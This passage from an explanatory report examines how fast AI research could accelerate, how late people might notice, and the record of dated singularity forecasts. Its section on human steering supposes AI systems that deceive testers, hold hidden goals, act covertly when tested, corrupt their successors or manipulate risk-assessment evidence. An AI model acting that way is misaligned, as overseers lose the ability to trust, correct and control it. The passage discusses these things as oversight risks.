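All these figures assume that the growth exponent is known. Li and colleagues also tried a range of values for the returns ratio r, based on an estimate that put it between 0.73 and 2.09. In that analysis, r had a 26 percent chance of being too low for any blow-up. When r was high enough, half of the blow-ups came within 17.3 months, but 15 percent took more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. The average wait in these cases was infinite, even though a blow-up was certain, because values of r barely above 1 imply waits of centuries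 or longer. Uncertainty about r therefore affects the latest dates more than the random timing of improvements does.

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development. They also count time only from the point when AI does all the research, and nobody knows when that will be.

### Not recognising it

Li and colleagues then asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Their observer records the waiting times between a fixed number of improvements, then decides once whether the pace is constant or rising. The table shows how many improvements the observer needs to keep the chance of error at or below 5 percent in either case. The last column follows from their model.

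| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Pace at the decision, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 times |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 3 times |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11 times |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 89 times |

The observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time is still left if progress comes in small steps. With doublings, the test produces a result only after software quality has risen 512-fold, when less than two months remain.

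When improvements are small, distinguishing an accelerating pace from a steady one takes roughly 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) observed improvements, where ℓ is the proportional rise in the pace with each improvement. A single wait between improvements provides almost no evidence, but the difference from a steady pace grows with every improvement, so the total evidence grows as the cube of the number observed. Improvements a tenth of the size require only about 4.6 times as many observations, and they arrive about ten times as often.

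This test is deliberately easy. The observer knows the normal pace, how strong the acceleration would be and when it would have begun, and sees every improvement as it happens. An observer who didn't know the normal pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues have not yet proved. If each improvement were 1 percent, the decision would take about nine months instead of 6.6. If the observer also didn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations would always be enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady progress. An observer who repeated the test after every improvement and stopped at the first positive result would also raise more false alarms.

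Real improvements are much harder to count. Li and colleagues recount that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone tracking the pace of discovery would have to decide whether to count 719 discoveries or a few hundred, and whether to date them to one day or to the months before it.

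METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of the delay in practice. About a year after the apparent acceleration began, METR still would not have been surprised by a speed-up factor of either 1.3 or 3.

Vinge expected in 1993 that the event that set off the singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest they were "just tweaking some parameters". But he also listed symptoms people might notice beforehand, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas spreading faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to become widely known. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted this might be because his own imagination was fading with age.

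In 1998, Vinge added two more symptoms. The best research groups would no longer be severely short of scientists and engineers, and people would build very large computer systems by methods closer to biology than to conventional engineering. The second has arguably appeared, since developers train language models instead of writing all their rules by hand. But that symptom concerns the kind of machine people build, so it could appear even if progress were steady. An end to the shortage of researchers would be better evidence of acceleration, because the feedback loop depends on AI adding to research labour.

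### The event horizon

Even if people recognised the acceleration in time, they might not be able to foresee where it would lead. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place superhuman civilisations millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

Vinge's argument depends more on the quality of thought than on its speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He called a machine that was merely a fast human mind "weakly superhuman", and people could at least imagine its thoughts. He thought the real difficulty was "strong superhumanity", which would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's.

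The strong form of the argument, which Yudkowsky set out in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that only someone as capable as a superhuman machine could know what it will do, so a future shaped by such machines is absolutely unpredictable.

People can often predict a result without predicting how it will come about. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart and would guess the same next move for either of them, but he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general claim that as an agent becomes more intelligent, observers grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but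 they knew what kind of position it was designed to reach.

A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that this reply requires knowing the agent's goal. A pinball bounces unpredictably, but anyone who knows the chance of each bounce can work out that the ball will end up at the bottom. But knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict the result of his game without also knowing that he is trying to win.

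Chess makes this easy because the goal is public and there are only two players. Outside chess, people may be wrong about what a machine is trying to achieve. If two equally strong machines want incompatible things, we can't tell from their goals which will succeed. And even a correct prediction that a machine will reach its goal doesn't cover the side effects of how it gets there. Someone could rightly predict that an AI system will double a company's profits without knowing how that will affect its customers. So the reply refutes the claim that nothing is predictable, but it leaves out much of what a government would want to know.

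Vinge gave up part of the strong claim in 1998. He said he had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity and mathematics, where it suggests a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". That is much weaker than saying that no description is possible. Hanson had argued that any creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels of intelligence at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though he still intuitively disagreed.

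Vinge had also begun to take seriously a more familiar kind of superhuman mind. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, while an enormous unconscious part gave it extraordinarily good intuition. People might then understand its decisions roughly as they understand those of a gifted colleague who cannot explain a hunch. Vinge thought that if the transition was gradual, trying to imagine such minds would be "a matter of life and death".

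### What limits still reveal

Some facts about the future hold however intelligent machines become. AI Impacts gives the example that not even a superintelligence could predict a pinball's path beyond about twelve bounces. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks after twelve bounces. No one can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. Even if someone could measure it a million times more precisely, they could predict fewer than nine more bounces.

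A machine that cannot calculate what will happen has to experiment, which takes time. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites authors who argue that the complexity of the environment limits prediction, and therefore intelligence. Such limits could make a rapid transition easier for people to follow, because experiments and construction leave visible traces.

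Some of these limits are firmer than others. A signal cannot travel faster than light, but the time it takes to build a factory depends on current methods, which AI might improve. Vinge warned that some barriers people regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions on our part", though he allowed that there could also be obstacles nobody has guessed. Planners can use the limits to rule out some futures, such as a world that replaces all its power stations in a week, but not to work out what people or machines will do with the electricity.

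### Asking forecasters about the effects

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much forecasters agree about acceleration and its effects. Their pilot study surveyed eight "experts", who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in general forecasting contests.

The study defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median probability was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

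The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Such evidence would therefore settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 fell well short of that standard. High scores on a set of day-long research tasks would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

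The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

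The experts and superforecasters disagreed partly about what the acceleration would mean. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention. Their scepticism about a doubling of energy use seems well founded, since the world would have to add as much supply in a year as it now uses in total. Their scepticism is less convincing for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which the study also considered, because such a disaster wouldn't require more energy supply.

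METR calls the results only suggestive. Eighteen people took part, the experts were not representative of their field, and participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The pilot shows that forecasters can nearly agree on the chance of an acceleration and still disagree sharply about its consequences, but it cannot show which group is right.

### AI as a forecaster

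AI might help with both questions, since by 2026 it could forecast some events about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

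| Contest | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best bots, by about 12 points per question, so combining many AI forecasts doesn't make up for including weak ones.

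Other contests gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on the institute's own test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published that August, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his year-old judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A bot was then leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success, but the tournament's leaderboard does not depend on his opinion.

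Scores like these are hard to interpret. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that a perfect record is worthless if every question is as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so contests can only compare forecasters with one another. Rankings can also reward forecasters for answering more questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, but it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

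*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious objection to ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Of those who had answered enough such questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably did better. One bot and the median of the superforecasters came closest. Parity between bots and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to a good estimate someone else supplied. Forecasters may have no such estimate to copy when predicting an unprecedented acceleration of AI research.

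At present, AI forecasters mostly extend human foresight. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the probabilities and reasoning of three AI systems beside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can compare them and judge the reasoning. If AI became clearly better at forecasting than people, readers might accept its probabilities without checking the reasoning. This would not necessarily end human prediction. Most people could not calculate tomorrow's weather, but they can plan around a forecast because similar forecasts have often been right.

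A track record takes time to build, however, because a forecast can't be scored until its date arrives, no matter how fast AI progresses. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-month wait for an answer would span as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. By then, the forecaster's past successes would come from a world with much weaker AI. Yudkowsky's chess argument also applies to machines: an AI system could no more predict the exact actions of a much more capable successor than a weak player could predict Kasparov's moves. Good results on elections or company sales would offer little reassurance about forecasts of AI progress, so people who want to rely on AI to warn of an acceleration should test it now on dated questions about AI progress itself.

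## When would human steering fail?

To steer AI progress, people have to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the situation changes too much for the action to work. They could lose this ability if events move too fast. They could also lose it if AI systems become too capable to control or are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people did not intend. More time would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

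### Reaction time

Reaction time is how long people take to notice, decide and act. Multiplying it by the speed-up factor gives the progress made in the meantime, measured in years at the old pace. If a government needs a year to respond and AI is improving twice as fast as before, the response arrives after what would previously have been two years of progress.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers and users of AI systems it classes as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed some of these duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The first date is about 16 months after the amendment took effect. If AI progress doubled in speed, those 16 months would bring as much progress as about 32 months did before, and if it sped up tenfold, they would bring more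 than 13 years' worth.

Companies can react faster than legislatures, but they also have delays. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outside checks take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July but was published 113 days later, on 5 November.

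| Delay | Calendar time | Old-pace progress at twice the speed | Old-pace progress at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| METR's review | 113 days | 7 months | 3 years |
| Longest gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| EU duties postponed to December 2027 | 16 months | 32 months | 13 years |
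| EU duties postponed to August 2028 | 24 months | 4 years | 20 years |

The first three rows mostly cover noticing, so deciding and acting would add to them.

The multiplication assumes a constant speed-up factor. If progress keeps accelerating, the right factor is the average over the whole reaction time, and a response that starts later spans more progress. In the hyperbolic example with ε = 0.39, a twelve-month response that begins immediately spans as much progress as 21 months at the initial pace. If it begins three months later, that rises to 35 months, and even an ideal observer could need more than three months to recognise the acceleration.

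AI might speed up the response too. If progress were ten times as fast, the EU's 16 months would have to shrink to about seven weeks to keep pace. AI could draft a law or analyse test results in minutes, but legislators would still have to debate and vote, and companies would need time to comply.

### Too fast or too capable?

Suppose all AI progress stopped for two years. If speed had been the only problem, regulators could finish their rules, researchers could finish testing existing systems, and people would be back in control. But the pause wouldn't help with a system that had been deceiving its testers unless someone discovered the deception or found a better way to control the system.

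People could also lose control while progress was slow. A company might spend a decade handing its research over to a system with a hidden goal, and in all that time see no reason to object. Conversely, a sudden burst of progress might produce only systems that did what their owners asked, but governments might still be unable to keep up with what the owners were asking for.

Anthropic's policy sets separate thresholds for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and for the automation of research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe, pervasive but undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists reasons this could be wrong, including that models may be better at acting covertly, or may recognise tests more often,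 than the company believes. Either would make problems harder to notice, however fast AI progresses.

Speed can make misalignment more dangerous. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between releases would give people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned AI that helped build its successors could also corrupt all of them. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers will have to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

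### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

People can shorten their reaction time by making some decisions in advance, so that a measurement triggers the response. Anthropic does this for AI research. Its threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

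"Dramatically" means that the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capability. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, for example, it would now have to grow about 81-fold a year. The new rate must be double the fastest pace that the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

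The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in capability. Cotra roughly calculated that doubling the rate of progress takes about a tenfold gain in productivity, rather than a twofold one.

Crossing the threshold calls for four measures, but not a pause: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development analysed with the help of AI, systematic tests for misalignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one independent outsider. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. It also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, such as protecting models even from a company's own chief executive, but does not promise to meet them if its competitors do not.

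In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the danger from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold in its August report and concluded that it had not reached the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

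METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that, around the time the review appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's companion assessment, which put the speed-up factor at about two, to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

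The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. With an estimate just below two, the company could postpone the extra precautions if someone else had to show that it had crossed the threshold, but not if the company had to show that it hadn't. The baseline also matters, because METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace was 20 percent above METR's baseline, a speed-up factor of 2 by METR's measure would be 1.67 under the policy.

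A threshold of two is therefore a poor early warning while the speed-up factor is so hard to measure. A lower threshold, perhaps 1.5, would cause more false alarms, but responding to them would be fairly easy if it mainly meant keeping better records and getting outside review. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible.

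### Proposals for slowing down

Several calls for a slowdown came from inside the industry in 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. SiliconANGLE reported in August that prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter warning about recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Brinsa reports that Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and that his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

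Ord lists several possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. The monthly limit targets speed most directly but would be hard to enforce. Suppose regulators wanted to hold Anthropic to its earlier rate of about 15 points a year on its capability index, or 1.25 points a month. An error of even 2 points in each score would be larger than a month's gain. Regulators would have to average over a year or more, so they might not detect a violation until long after it happened.

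Pauses at set levels avoid this problem because regulators need to measure only a level, not a rate. They can also lower the average pace. If AI progressed at ten times the old rate for one month and then stopped for nine, it would make ten months' worth of progress in ten months. But all of that progress would come in the first month, so people would have to study its effects during the pause. Someone would also have to decide in advance what evidence would end the pause, or it might end because the companies were impatient.

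Delaying the release of a model does much less to slow research. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release a more powerful model, which it called Model 2, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Such delays protect the public from misuse, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. They also leave the public knowing less about how capable the best models are.

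In a joint slowdown, each company would need to know that the others were complying. The rate of progress would be hard to verify, since METR found it hard to measure even inside one cooperative company. Inspectors could more easily count chips or check how companies used them, but better software would let a company make progress with the same chips. Governments could also act without the companies' agreement. Mowshowitz points out that "we could stop the labs", and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to learn what it knows.

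### Objections and the antitrust dispute

The case against one company pausing alone is fairly strong. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The cautious developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. The faster its rivals progressed, the further behind a pause of a given length would leave it.

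But every leading company can make this argument about the others, and if all of them accept it, none slows down. The argument is also convenient for a company that earns money by continuing. It doesn't count against a joint slowdown, and Anthropic's policy has separate commitments for that case, which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic also remains free to pause alone.

The objections to a joint slowdown are that it would delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, and that it might be impossible to enforce. If only law-abiding companies slowed down, the others could take the lead. In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* welcomes the warning but argues that Anthropic understated the risks and the extraordinary barriers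 to controlling the technology.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle in the United States. An agreement between rival companies to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel, whatever the motive. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

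Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may share, but it would protect them less than an exemption would if they agreed to slow their own AI progress. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would not depend on an agreement between rivals, but a legislature would have to pass it.

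### Moving researchers from capabilities to safety

A company could also keep all its AI researchers working but move some of them from capabilities research to safety research. Li and colleagues derived the effect in the model of fully automated research, where the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, A.

If a constant share θ of the researchers does other work, the blow-up takes (1 − θ)^(−λ) times as long to arrive. With λ = 1.40, moving half of them to other work delays the blow-up from 16.65 months to about 44. With λ = 0.70 and the same returns ratio r, the same move delays it from 33 months to 54. No constant share below 100 percent prevents the blow-up, because the remaining researchers still multiply as A grows.

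Increasing the share not working on capabilities as A grows can prevent a blow-up. Suppose the share still working on capabilities shrinks as (A/A₀)^(−γ), where A₀ is the starting value of A and γ (gamma) sets how fast the share shrinks. Li and colleagues prove that there is no blow-up if γ is at least 1 − 1/r, which is about 0.279 in their illustration. Growth is exponential when γ equals that threshold.

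| Software quality, compared with the start | Share of researchers moved | Researchers left on capabilities, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 47 percent | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 85 percent | 146 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 98 percent | about 21,000 times |

The number of researchers working on capabilities still rises, but only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so software quality keeps doubling every 4.5 months. That is still very fast, and the company would have to give up a growing share of the advantage that automation offers.

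The share of researchers the company must move also depends on r, which nobody knows well. By the time software is ten times as good as at the start, the company must have moved 32 percent of them if r is 1.2, but 68 percent if r is 2. A company that planned for an r of 1.2 when the correct value was 2 would only delay the blow-up.

Even without a blow-up, people's ability to oversee AI might not keep pace with its capabilities. Li and colleagues call this ability S and model its growth with a research equation that has its own labour and difficulty exponents. If a constant share of researchers works on safety, the trend in S/A as the blow-up approaches depends on which field has the larger growth exponent (the labour exponent minus the difficulty exponent). With growth exponents of 0.39 for capabilities and 0.2 for oversight, oversight eventually falls behind even if 90 percent of researchers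 work on it. The share affects the final ratio only if the two growth exponents are exactly equal.

Moving a rising share of researchers to oversight does not guarantee success either. In one example, Li and colleagues set λ = 2 and β = 1 for capabilities, and the reverse for oversight. The company moves researchers to oversight just fast enough to keep capability growth exponential. If S and A both start at 1, then by the time A reaches 100, 90 percent of the researchers work on oversight but S is only about 13. When A reaches 10,000, the share is 99 percent and S is about 140. The exponents are not realistic estimates, but the example shows that a company can avoid a blow-up and still lose its ability to oversee its systems.

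Li and colleagues warn against concluding that safety spending is useless, because they simply assume that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate, and because spending a constant share on safety can still provide valuable time. In their worked example, moving half the researchers to safety delays a thousandfold improvement in software from 15.5 months to 41. Whether two extra years would be enough depends on how productive oversight research is, so they suggest measuring its exponents as well as its budget.

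## How have dated forecasts of a singularity fared?

One of the most precise forecasts of a singularity was for 13 November 2026. It concerned world population rather than machines, but it used the same kind of growth equation as the models of AI research. The equation fitted past population data very well, but the forecast failed.

### World population and 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that world population would approach infinity on that day "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people might be different. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. They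 therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

This is the growth equation with population in place of software quality and 1/k in place of ε. Its solution is

N = K/τ^k,

where τ (tau) is the number of years left before the blow-up, and K and k are constants.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best-fitting curve was population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99, which becomes infinite at 2026.87, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7 percent.

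Because k is almost 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left. For 1960, with 67 years left, it gave 2.8 billion people, and the actual population was about 3 billion. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, so the population would double by 1994, again by 2010, again by late 2018, and so on. Von Foerster and colleagues give 0.445 as the fraction of remaining time each doubling takes, but their equation and constants imply 0.50.

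The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November, but the uncertainty runs from 2021 to 2032, so the data were too imprecise to determine the year, let alone the day. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day, which was von Foerster's birthday, a joke.

The forecast extrapolated much further in population than in time. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that the date lay only 4 percent beyond their last observation, measured in calendar years. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But on their curve, population had doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it had to double infinitely many times in the next 68 years.

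### When the curve stopped fitting

The world population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared, and then fell along with birth rates (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Yet the formula's totals remained fairly accurate until the 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that they began to go wrong around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still slightly above the formula's prediction in 1994.

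The total kept fitting for so long because the real population had started above the curve. The formula required growth of 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 3 percent in 1994. Real growth was slowing for most of that time, so anyone who watched the growth rate could have seen the forecast failing long before the failure was visible in the total. The curve took three decades to catch up with the real population, and then the gap widened quickly. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026, whereas the world has only recently passed 8 billion.

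Population growth stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for that possibility. This is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for keeping the population constant. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

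The proposal is good evidence that the authors did not expect infinitely many people. Rocha (2026) recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster told him the model was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that a stationary model was hopeless and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. This is one admirer's memory of a conversation, but it fits the text. The worry was still serious. The original paper expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations, and concludes that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

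The curve fit nearly two thousand years of population data well, but the data could not reveal the limit because it had not yet taken effect. For most of that time, better technology allowed more children to survive, and population estimates could not show how many children people would want once they were richer. The margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve was right, so it did not cover the risk that the curve was wrong.

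*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes the failure as a broken feedback loop. More people had produced more technology, which supported still more people, until growing wealth stopped leading to larger families. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop, because money could then buy researchers directly. If so, the old curve might describe the future better than the past sixty years suggest, though the date it predicted would still be wrong.

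### Earlier and later dates

Long before von Foerster, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that Adams turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, then extended it to human thought. In 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This had not happened by the end of 2025, although it is hard to say exactly what should have become infinite, because Adams had no unit for thought.

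Good's 1965 forecast was easier to check. He considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), but nobody did. He based the date on judgment rather than extrapolating a curve. Its failure does not count against his argument that such a machine would start an intelligence explosion, because the machine never existed.

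The same catalogue lists several other forecasts that predicted machine abilities too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 his colleague Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and in 1988 Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010. These cases show that eminent researchers have been far too optimistic, but not how often, because the catalogue includes only forecasts that failed or are still open.

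In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Kurzweil extrapolated the computing power that a dollar buys, and he expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. *The Singularity Is Near* forecasts that machine intelligence in 2045 will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005.

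Two later forecasts returned to von Foerster's method. In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves to population, economic output and stock indices, and got a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970 and took this as a sign that the world was starting to shift to a different kind of growth. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a model with random shocks to twelve thousand years of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Its median date for infinite output was 2047, though Roodman did not take the infinity literally.

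| Forecaster | Quantity extrapolated | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | coal output, then human thought | 2025 at the latest | failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | world population | 13 November 2026 | failed |
| Good | none; a judgment | by 2000 | failed |
| Vinge | computer hardware | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil | computing power per dollar | human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | open |
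| Johansen and Sornette | population, output and stock indices | 2042 to 2062 | open, but population has left the curve |
| Roodman | gross world product | median 2047 | open |

The last two forecasts can be checked before their dates. In the growth equation, the proportional growth rate is 1/(ετ). If ε is 1 and the blow-up comes in 2047, world output should now be growing by about 5 percent a year, and by 10 percent in 2037. The usual rate is about 3 percent, so growth is already behind the simplest curve that leads to Roodman's median date. Population growth similarly fell behind von Foerster's curve decades before total population did.

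### The dispute over milestone charts

Kurzweil also supports his forecast with charts of milestones, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the gaps between milestones seem to be shrinking towards zero.

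The shape of such a chart depends on which events its maker includes. Suppose someone chooses events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so they shrink tenfold each time and seem to approach zero today. But people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Someone who chose events the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps approaching zero in 1900.

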